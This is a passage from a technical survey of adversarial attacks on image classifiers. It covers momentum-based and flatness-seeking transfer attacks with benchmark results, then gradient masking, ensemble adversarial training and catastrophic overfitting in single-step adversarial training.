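VMI-FGSM, from *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), samples at random but uses the samples as a correction. At each step it compares the average gradient around the image with the gradient at the image itself, and it applies the difference at the following step:

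$$v_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(x'_t + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x'_t, y)$$

$$q_t = v_t + \nabla_x J(x'_t, y), \qquad g_{t+1} = \frac{q_t}{\|q_t\|_1} + \mu\, g_t$$

Each r is a small random change, and q is the corrected gradient. The paper calls v the gradient variance, although it is a difference between gradients, not a statistical variance. Suppose one pixel value had a gradient of −0.2 at the previous image, and the average gradient around that image was 0.3. The correction is then 0.5. If the gradient at the current image is −0.1, the corrected value is 0.4, so the pixel value's contribution to the total changes from negative to positive.

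If the correction were computed at the current image instead of the previous one, the two gradients at that image would cancel, leaving the average of the surrounding gradients. Wang, Ge and colleagues write the method in this simpler form. In both forms, VMI-FGSM reduces the influence of a gradient that holds at only one point.

### Crafting an image as training

Dong and colleagues also compared making an adversarial image to training a model. A good model generalises to data it has not seen, and a good adversarial image fools models other than the surrogate. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, so an image that fools only the surrogate is overfitted, as Kurakin and colleagues had suspected of images from iterative attacks. In this analogy, attacking one surrogate is like training on a single example.

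The analogy holds for long attacks. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on a ResNet-50 surrogate and a different target model, Visformer, as the number of steps grew, and observed overfitting in both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Developers often stop training models early to avoid overfitting.

Lin and colleagues also found a way to get more from one surrogate model. They observed that a network's loss changes little when every pixel value shrinks by the same factor, so they treated scaled copies of an image as if each had gone to a different model, a method they called model augmentation. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, averaging over scaled copies raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 37.4% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues could not explain why scaling changes the loss so little, but suggested that a normalisation layer might be responsible.

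The analogy has been less reliable for choosing optimisers. Dong and colleagues expected other methods that help models generalise to help attacks transfer, and Lin and colleagues named Adam as one, a standard training method that combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. But AI-FGTM, an attack based on Adam, reached 33.0% on Inception v3 in the benchmark, below MI-FGSM's 37.4%.

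### Flat maxima

Models often generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, a wide region of low training loss, than when it ends in a narrow one. By analogy, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* that adversarial examples transfer better from a flat maximum, where the surrogate's loss stays high when the image changes slightly.

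A one-dimensional example gives the intuition. Near a maximum x* with curvature κ, the loss at a distance d from the top is about

$$J(x^* + d) \approx J(x^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa d^2$$

Suppose the surrogate has a sharp peak with a loss of 10 and a curvature of 16, and a flat peak with a loss of 8 and a curvature of 1, and the target has the same two peaks, each shifted by 1. An image at the top of the surrogate's sharp peak has a loss of only 2 on the target, while one at the top of the flat peak has a loss of 7.5. An attack that only maximises the surrogate's loss would move the image to the sharp peak. The argument assumes that the target's loss resembles a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, which may not be true of two very different networks. Ge and colleagues presented the link between flatness and transfer as a hypothesis and supported it with experiments in which their attack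 reached flatter regions and transferred better.

RAP, an earlier attack, looks for flat regions by maximising the lowest loss in a small neighbourhood. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) writes its aim in this form, given here in the notation used above:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \;\; \min_{\|z - x'\|_\infty \le \xi} \; J(z, y)$$

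The inner search looks for the point with the lowest loss within a distance ξ of the altered image, and the outer search moves the image to make that lowest loss as high as possible. A sharp peak scores badly because nearby points have a low loss.

PGN, the attack of Ge and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for steepness. In outline, it maximises

$$J(x', y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_x J(x', y)\|_2$$

at points around the image, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the gradient of the penalty directly would require second derivatives of the loss. Their product with a direction is roughly the difference between two ordinary gradients taken a short distance apart. If u is the uphill direction and h is a short distance, the gradient of the whole expression is approximately

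$$\Big(1 - \tfrac{\lambda}{h}\Big)\nabla_x J(x', y) + \tfrac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla_x J(x' - h u,\, y)$$

PGN therefore averages the gradient at one point with the gradient slightly downhill from it, then repeats this for several random points around the image. MI-FGSM does something similar without computing extra gradients. The earlier images on its path usually had a lower loss, so its running total of gradients also combines the current gradient with gradients from further downhill.

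MEF, introduced in the 2024 paper, combines the approaches of RAP and PGN. It samples random points around the image, shifts each towards an estimate of the worst nearby case, and averages the gradients at the shifted points. To save computation, it reuses gradients from the previous step to make these shifts.

The benefit of flatness is hard to distinguish from the benefit of averaging gradients, and flatness and steadier directions may be largely the same effect. The average gradient over a neighbourhood is the gradient of a smoothed loss, where each point's value is the average loss around it. Smoothing lowers a sharp peak far more than a flat one. VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM therefore also favour flat regions, although their papers describe the aim as steadier directions and less overfitting.

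### Larger changes

Dong and colleagues briefly mentioned a much simpler possible explanation. Steadier steps cancel each other out less, so the final change to the image has a larger L2 norm, and larger changes may transfer better. In the two-pixel example above, I-FGSM ended at (0, 4), a change of length 4, and MI-FGSM ended at (4, 4), a change of length about 5.7, with both inside the same per-pixel limit.

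In a real attack the difference could be larger. If a pixel value moved up or down at random in each of T steps of size ε/T, its typical net change would be ε/√T. With ε = 16 and ten steps, that is about 5, compared with 16 if every step went in the same direction. Real gradients are not random, so the net change with I-FGSM should fall between these figures, and with MI-FGSM it should be closer to 16.

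I-FGSM's perturbations are shorter than FGSM's, which could explain much of why they transfer worse. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full budget, so its perturbations are as long as the limit allows. Length cannot explain why MI-FGSM transfers better than FGSM, because MI-FGSM's perturbations are at most as long. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM had a higher success rate than FGSM on every network other than the surrogate, whichever surrogate was used.

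Comparisons of how visible the changes are support the same conclusion. In the ResNet-34 tests by Tao, Long and colleagues, RAP had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 68.0 and fooled Inception v3 on 50.3% of images, while PGN had a distance of 56.4 and fooled it on 59.5%. PGN therefore gained its advantage without a more conspicuous change, although this distance is not the same as length. Stretching the changes made by I-FGSM to the same length as those made by MI-FGSM and comparing the success rates would test Dong and colleagues' suggestion directly.

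### Steps that do not settle

Tao, Dai and colleagues blame the sign function itself. They rewrite the I-FGSM step for a single pixel value i, whose gradient is ∇ᵢ, as an ordinary gradient step:

$$\alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|\nabla_i|}\cdot \nabla_i$$

The effective step size is α divided by the gradient's magnitude. When that magnitude falls from 0.1 to 0.01 near a maximum, the effective step size rises from 10α to 100α. Standard convergence proofs require step sizes to shrink over time, but here they grow as the attack approaches the maximum. MI-FGSM has the same problem with its accumulated gradient, although that total fluctuates less than a single gradient does.

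The main evidence is that transfer falls sharply as I-FGSM takes more steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception v3 as the target and a budget of 16/255, I-FGSM succeeded on 37.1% of images with two steps but only 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM's success rate also fell with more steps, but by less.

Overfitting to the surrogate and a smaller total change to the image both fit the fall better than overshooting and oscillation, the causes Tao, Dai and colleagues propose. The step size is ε/T, so going from two steps to twenty cuts each step from 8 to 0.8, and smaller steps should overshoot less. Under the random-step estimate above, the typical change to a pixel value also drops, from about 11 with two steps to less than 4 with twenty.

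#### Decreasing step sizes

Their remedy allows the effective step size for each pixel value to shrink but never to grow. Added to MI-FGSM, it replaces the sign step with

$$d_{t,i} = \min\!\Big(\frac{1}{|g_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\Big), \qquad x'_{t+1,i} = x'_{t,i} + \alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, g_{t+1,i}$$

and then clips the result to the budget. The multiplier d starts at 1. Without the minimum, d would always be 1/|g| and the rule would reduce to MI-FGSM's sign step.

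Suppose the accumulated total for one pixel value is 2, 4, 1 and −0.5 over four steps. With α = 1, MI-FGSM moves the value by 1, 1, 1 and −1. The new rule multiplies the totals by 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, so it moves the value by 1, 1, 0.25 and −0.125. Under this rule, the pixel value moves by the full α while its total is growing and by less once the total shrinks.

The attack raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3 and from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16, but only from 23.1% to 23.3% on PiT, a vision transformer. Adding it to MEF raised the success rate from 91.2% to 93.4% on Inception v3 but lowered it from 65.3% to 58.7% on ViT, another transformer.

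The gains may not come entirely from the decreasing steps, because the new attack also used a base step two to four times the standard ε/T, while MI-FGSM kept its usual setting. When Tao, Dai and colleagues varied the base step, the success rate on Inception v3 rose with it and levelled off at about 47% once the step was more than twice the standard one. Running MI-FGSM with the same base step would show how much the decreasing rule adds.

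#### What the proof assumes

Tao, Dai and colleagues also prove that their version of MI-FGSM converges. Their bound on the gap between the highest possible loss and the loss the attack reaches shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound. The proof assumes that the surrogate's loss is concave within the budget, meaning it forms a single dome without separate peaks.

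They justify this assumption by noting that the budget is small and that a successful attack raises the loss, but a loss can rise without being concave. For a linear classifier, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the pixel values, so it reaches its highest value at a corner of the allowed region. With two classes, a single FGSM step lands on that corner. The assumption also rules out the local maxima that Dong and colleagues' explanation is about.

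The proof also uses step sizes that shrink as 1/√t and applies to the average of all the images along the path, while the experiments use a constant base step and keep the last image. Most importantly, the proof is about the loss on the surrogate, and convergence there does not imply anything about another network.

#### An adaptive scale

AdaMI, the December 2025 attack in which Tao, Long and colleagues replaced the sign step, computes its scale from past totals as follows:

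$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta\, v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1,i}^2, \qquad x'_{t+1,i} = x'_{t,i} + \alpha_t\,\frac{g_{t+1,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i}}}$$

The attack also adds a tiny constant to v to avoid dividing by zero, and clips the result. If β = 0, the scale depends only on the current total and the method becomes MI-FGSM. With a larger β, the attack takes a smaller step for a pixel value whose total has recently shrunk. The convergence proof again assumes a concave loss.

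Adding this scale to NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM, PGN and an earlier version of MEF raised their success rates on Inception v3 by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. With 1,000 images, differences that small are hard to tell from chance in any one comparison, though nearly all of them were in the same direction.

The same experiments also tested AdaGrad, an optimisation method that uses past gradients to set the size of each step but takes its direction only from the current gradient. It raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 20.6% to 21.4%. MI-FGSM, which uses past gradients for the direction, reached 36.8%, so most of the benefit of momentum comes from the direction of the steps. Better optimisation on the surrogate did not help by itself either, since AutoAttack, a much stronger set of attacks for white-box testing, had a transfer success rate of 20.7%, about the same as I-FGSM.

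### Comparing the variants

The benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues tested these attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255, ten steps and a ResNet-50 surrogate. The targets include three other convolutional networks (the older type of image classifier) and four vision transformers. The table gives success rates in percent on three of these targets. It also includes GNP, which penalises steepness, and GRA, which averages gradients from around the image and takes smaller steps where their signs keep changing.

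| Attack | Main addition to I-FGSM | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | none | 17.7 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | accumulated gradients | 37.4 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| NI-FGSM | looking ahead along the total | 38.9 | 66.5 | 15.4 |
| GNP | penalty on steepness | 45.8 | 68.9 | 16.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | correction from random nearby points | 57.3 | 70.8 | 31.9 |
| RAP | worst nearby point | 63.0 | 87.8 | 23.8 |
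| EMI-FGSM | average along the last gradient | 64.3 | 84.7 | 25.2 |
| GRA | average of nearby gradients, smaller steps | 81.9 | 84.6 | 46.3 |
| PGN | penalty on steepness, averaged nearby | 85.5 | 88.7 | 50.1 |
| MEF | average over poor nearby points | 91.4 | 95.3 | 68.4 |

Ten of the 21 newer gradient-based attacks that the benchmark lists after VMI-FGSM had a lower success rate than VMI-FGSM on Inception v3. AI-FGTM reached only 33.0%, and AdaMSI-FGM, which replaces the sign function to fix its failure to converge, reached only 39.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons that left out the strongest earlier attacks. A published improvement over MI-FGSM is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind the new attack.

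Failure to converge may weaken plain iterative attacks somewhat, but the results show that it cannot be the main reason they transfer badly. Attacks that mainly repair the sign step gain at most a few points over MI-FGSM, while attacks that average gradients from around the image gain 20 to 54 points on Inception v3.

The effects of flatness and averaging are much harder to separate. GNP, which penalises steepness without random sampling, performs much worse than VMI-FGSM, which samples but has no such penalty. GRA has no explicit flatness target either, yet it comes within four points of PGN on Inception v3. Averaging seems to account for much of PGN's advantage. MEF's further gain could come from its search for poor nearby points, but MEF also uses a different sampling distance and number of samples from PGN.

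The case for explicit flatness looks weaker with other surrogates. When Tao, Dai and colleagues used VGG-16 as the surrogate, GRA fooled Inception v3 on 79.6% of images, PGN on 80.8% and MEF on 82.8%. With ViT as the surrogate, the figures were 71.4%, 75.4% and 78.1%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between GRA and MEF was about three points with VGG-16 and seven with ViT, compared with nearly ten with ResNet-50 in the benchmark.

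The attacks also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The benchmark runs each for ten steps, but EMI-FGSM computes eleven gradients per step and MI-FGSM only one. In the timing test by Tao, Long and colleagues, the earlier version of MEF took 288 seconds and MI-FGSM took 21. More computation does not always improve transfer, since I-FGSM transfers worse with more steps. The additional gradients seem to help only when they are computed at points off the attack's own path.

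All of these comparisons use ordinary surrogate and target models trained on ImageNet. The success rates of the attacks in the table span 10 percentage points against the benchmark's adversarially trained network and 74 against Inception v3. In a study of attackers that train a surrogate on the target's outputs, Juuti and colleagues found a case in which momentum lowered transfer.

In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) argue that transfer depends not only on the attack's path but also on its starting point and the surrogate's weights, which none of the attacks above change. Their method, BMAT, learns a small initial change to the image while temporarily adjusting the surrogate's weights, then runs an ordinary attack from that starting point. They report a 26.2% gain in success rate on ImageNet, across ten targets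 and sixteen existing attacks. However, BMAT used Inception v3 as a second model to judge the initial change, so some of the gain may come from using two networks instead of one.

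## How single-step adversarial training hides a model's gradients

Every attack described so far moves an image along the gradient of some network's loss. A network can therefore seem robust because its gradients point in useless directions, even though changes within the budget would still fool it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this problem, called gradient masking, as one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. Some defences mask gradients by design, for example with operations that have no derivative, but in single-step adversarial training the masking arises through learning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) draws this distinction.

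The main evidence comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who re-examined the adversarially trained ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had expected to withstand black-box attacks. They found that it resisted one-step attacks largely because training had weakened those attacks.

### Two ways to satisfy the training objective

In place of the highest loss within the budget, single-step training uses the loss after one gradient step:

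$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J\big(\theta,\, x_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The weights θ affect the loss on the attacked image, and they also affect the image itself because the attack uses the network's gradient. Training can therefore lower this loss either by making the network classify damaging images correctly or by changing the gradient so that the attack no longer finds damaging images.

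Tramèr and colleagues describe the two outcomes by comparing the loss that the one-step attack reaches with the highest loss within the budget:

$$\text{robust:}\quad J(x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x', y) \approx 0$$

$$\text{masked:}\quad J(x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x', y)$$

If a model is robust, no allowed change to the image does much harm. Harmful changes still exist for a model with masked gradients, but its loss curves so sharply near the image that a single gradient step misses them. Tramèr and colleagues call the masked solution a degenerate global minimum because it can satisfy the training objective just as well as the robust solution does.

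A hypothetical image with one pixel value shows how this can happen. The budget is 16, and the table gives the network's loss after each change to the pixel.

| Change | −16 | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 | +16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 5 |

At the original image, the loss rises slightly as the pixel value decreases, so FGSM lowers the pixel by 16 and ends at a loss of 0.1. The developer sees a low training loss, although raising the pixel by 16 would give a loss of 5. An attacker who computes the gradient on a different network is unaffected by the small bump at −1. If that network's loss rises as the pixel value increases, the attacker raises the pixel and fools the target.

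The argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to shape its loss this way. It shows that a masked solution can exist, but not that training reaches one.

### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues used a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, which Kurakin and colleagues had used in training. They compared the loss it produced with the highest loss that an iterative attack could find. On average over 1,000 images, the one-step attack reached 19% of that loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained Inception v3. The true maximum may be higher than the iterative attack found, so both percentages could overstate the one-step attack's performance.

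The direction of the one-step attack also became less useful, as the cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full budget, these similarities would mean that they agreed on the direction for 56.5% and 51% of the values respectively, compared with 50% by chance. Even the ordinary network was far from linear, but its gradient carried some information about where an iterative attack would end up.

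The adversarially trained network had larger but less informative gradients than the ordinary one. Their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10. A network can also defeat gradient attacks by making its loss almost flat near the image, but these lengths rule out that cause here.

Tramèr and colleagues then measured error rates on 10,000 images with a budget of 16. The table gives these rates and those on the full clean test set, in percent.

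| Images | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| One step, computed on Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.1 | 35.2 |
| Two steps, computed on the network itself | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step, on the network itself | 80.0 | 64.8 |

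Adversarial training cut the network's error rate on its own one-step examples by 43 percentage points, but on transferred examples by only about 7. After training, the network's own examples raised its error rate less than 5 points above the clean rate, while examples from Inception v4 raised it about 14. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so a higher success rate for transferred examples is a sign of gradient masking. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) uses this comparison to check its own defence.

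One-step examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks. Inception v4 mislabelled 39.2% of the images made on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained version. If training had only taught the network to recognise one-step examples, the two sets of images should have fooled Inception v4 about equally often. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer wanted.

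The effect appeared in more than one network and dataset. On Inception-ResNet v2, the one-step attack's share of the best loss fell from 17% to 8%. On MNIST, it fell to 1% or less in three of the five small networks tested. The share was still 16% in the network closest to linear, as expected from the argument, and 8% in one that randomly dropped parts of its input during training.

### The random-step attack

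If the misleading curvature lies close to the original image, an attacker should be able to avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that does this, called R+FGSM:

$$\tilde x = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(r), \qquad x' = \tilde x + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\tilde x, y)\big)$$

Here r is random noise with one entry per pixel value, and the attack computes only one gradient. With ε = 16 and α = 8, a pixel value of 120 first moves to 112 or 128 at random. The gradient step then moves it up or down by 8, so it ends at 104, 120 or 136.

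When the random step and the gradient step move a pixel value in opposite directions, they cancel. If the two directions were unrelated, this would leave about half the pixel values unchanged, so R+FGSM would change the image less than FGSM does. Yet R+FGSM is much stronger against the adversarially trained Inception v3, with an error rate of 64.8% compared with 26.6% for FGSM when the attacks target the least likely class. In the one-pixel example, a random step to +8 reaches a point where the loss rises steeply to the right, and the gradient step then reaches the loss of 5.

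The random step even beat an attack with two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%. For this network, a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original image. The problem was milder in the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, where a random step raised the error rate from 21.4% to 37.5% and two gradient steps raised it to 41.6%.

Masking also varied greatly between images. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues looked for up to 100 harmful changes that were aligned with the gradient and at right angles to one another. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, with budgets of 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. An average success rate can therefore obscure a minority of images on which the network has almost no protection.

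R+FGSM exposes gradient masking in the white-box setting, but it is a poor transfer attack. When Tramèr and colleagues added the random step to examples made on Inception v4, the adversarially trained Inception v3 mislabelled 31.4% of them, compared with 36.3% without it. The random step helps less on an ordinary surrogate, which has much less masking, and it uses up part of the perturbation budget.

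Training on the random-step attack, R+FGSM, did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy is ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples don't depend on the network being trained. For each batch, the method randomly selects either that network or one of several fixed, pretrained networks and computes one-step adversarial examples on it. These examples make up half of the batch, and the other half is clean.

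If the network being trained starts to mask its gradients, the adversarial examples made from those gradients become harmless. Examples from the fixed networks remain harmful because the fixed networks' gradients do not depend on the weights of the network being trained. In the one-pixel example, a fixed network could keep supplying the image at +16, where the loss is 5. The network being trained can lower its loss on that image only by learning to classify it correctly.

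The fixed examples from other networks make masking less useful for lowering the training loss, but a network could still learn to classify all of them correctly while masking its gradients against its own attack. It could also remain vulnerable to changes that none of the networks used in training produce.

The ens3 version of Inception v3 trained on examples from itself, an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. The ens4 version added an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2, and the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 used fixed copies of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2. Developers can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, so each batch takes less computation than in ordinary single-step training. However, the ens3 and ens4 networks needed 280 passes through the training data, while the network of Kurakin and colleagues needed 187. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the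 slower training to harder examples and smaller batches.

#### What the theorem promises

Tramèr and colleagues also proved a theorem that, informally, bounds a network's error against a new black-box attacker. The bound holds if the network resists the fixed attackers used in training and the new attacker is not much stronger on average. The result comes from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one source of data and then applied to another.

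In the formal version, the following holds with probability at least 1 − p for every network in the chosen class:

$$\big|\hat R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{new}}\big| \;\le\; \operatorname{disc} + 2\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the average loss on N training examples and the expected loss on the new attacker's examples. The term $\mathcal{R}_N$ depends on how flexible the class of networks is. Both this term and the last one shrink as N grows.

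The discrepancy, disc, does not shrink with more data. Two networks may give the same label more often on a training attacker's images than on the new attacker's images, or less often. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of networks in the class, averaged over the training attackers. It is small when networks would rank in much the same order of robustness under the new attack as under the old ones.

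Tramèr and colleagues did not estimate the discrepancy for any real attack, and it could be large for deep networks. If the class contains two networks that agree on every old example and disagree on every new one, the discrepancy reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. A class of very flexible networks may well contain such a pair.

The theorem also assumes that all the training examples come from the fixed networks, which simplifies the actual method. It covers only attackers whose examples do not depend on the finished network, so it gives no guarantee in the white-box setting. Its condition on the new attacker's strength matters in practice because momentum-based attacks later produced examples that transferred better than the one-step examples used in training. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that guarantees against arbitrary attackers seemed out of reach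 on ImageNet and relied on experiments instead.

#### Original results

They tested each network with 20 transfer attacks. They ran five methods, including FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, on three networks not used in training, first on each one separately and then on all three together. The table gives error rates in percent, with the highest of the 20 in the last column.

| Network and training | Clean images | Own one-step examples | Worst transfer attack |
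|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Ensemble training lowered Inception v3's worst transfer error from 40.8% to about 34%. The improvement looks larger after subtracting each network's error on clean images. The worst attack added about 19 percentage points to the single-step network's error rate, but only 9 or 10 to those of the ensemble-trained versions. It added about 7 to the error rate of the best network, the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2.

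Using more outside networks helped very little. The worst transfer error of ens4 was only 0.6 points lower than that of ens3, while its error rate on its own one-step examples was 13 points higher. In training, ens4's own examples made up a quarter of the adversarial examples, compared with a third for ens3. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from using examples that the network could not influence, and less from their variety.

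The gradients were also less masked. The one-step attack reached 13% of the best loss found on ens3 and 18% on ens4, close to the ordinary network's 19%. Two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step. But white-box attacks with a random step or several gradient steps still fooled these networks about as often as they fooled the single-step network, so reducing the masking did not make them robust.

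In the first development round of the 2017 NIPS contest, the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 defences, with 95.3% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organisers had chosen photographs that were easy to classify, and the network scored 97.9% on them without any attack.

Among the 20 attacks, FGSM examples transferred best, iterative ones transferred poorly, and attacking three networks together brought no improvement. The error rates therefore measured resistance to weak transfer attacks. Adding momentum to iterative attacks soon produced much higher error rates.

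### When single-step training works

Researchers had largely dismissed single-step training before Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that small changes could make it work. Their attack starts from a random point anywhere within the budget, takes one gradient step and clips the result. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack.

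| Starting point | Step size | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00 |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.00 |

Multi-step training reached 50.69% with the same techniques for speeding up training, but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Wong and colleagues' single-step method resembles training on R+FGSM, but the differences in detail greatly affected the results. On MNIST, they measured an average robust accuracy of 34.6% for networks trained with R+FGSM and 86.2% for networks trained with their own version. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 36 points for R+FGSM and less than one point for their version.

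They also found that in failed runs the network gains some robustness and then suddenly loses it, which they named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10 around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby fell from 0.95 to 0.05. These are the signs of the masked solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described, and they appeared during a single pass through the data.

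#### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by producing more varied training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel value in a ten-step attack to change by the full budget. Training on these less varied examples gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary ten-step attack.

They argued instead that the random start helps by making the overall change to the image smaller, because a gradient is more accurate over a shorter distance. In support of this, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% when they stopped it before any collapse, against 45.6% with the random start. The random start also only delays the problem, since robust accuracy was again 0% with a budget of 10/255.

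Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, put more weight on variety in step size. They describe a collapsed network, trained with a budget of 8/255, that resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but failed against steps of 2/255. It had learned to classify the points that the training attack produced, but not those in between. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier experiment, which removed variety from a ten-step attack that, unlike a one-step attack, can correct its course.

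Their method, SORA, adjusts the step size to the shape of the loss. It compares the gradient used to make an adversarial example with the gradient at the finished example, which training computes anyway. If the two differ too much, the method takes smaller steps in the next batch. In one run of plain FGSM training, the similarity between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

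Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when nearby gradients point in different directions:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x + \eta, y)\big)$$

Here η is a random change within the budget. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

#### How a collapse develops

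A small change inside a network may be enough to make its gradients fail. In a one-layer network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the failure to one filter that had become an edge detector and greatly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the similarity between gradients at nearby inputs from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify the responsible filters in deeper networks.

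Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a deeper network through the collapse by saving its weights every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

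Pan then mixed the collapsed weights with a running average of earlier weights in different proportions. As the mix moved from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. This is close to a direct test of Tramèr and colleagues' claim that the training objective has nearly the same value for a robust network and a masked one. Pan measured one type of network on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet networks of 2017 may not have behaved the same way.

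Iterative attacks with few, small steps can also miss the collapse. Under a three-step PGD attack, the collapsed network's accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, so the attack failed to reveal the masking.

Other researchers look for the cause in the training examples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few adversarial examples begin to lower the loss they are meant to raise, as FGSM did in the one-pixel example. Its method penalises these examples. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a particular trigger pattern. In this comparison, the training attack supplies the trigger.

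*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a few batches of PGD training let a collapsed network regain its robustness quickly. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs ended in collapse with this rule, compared with two of four without it. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

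#### How close it comes to multi-step training

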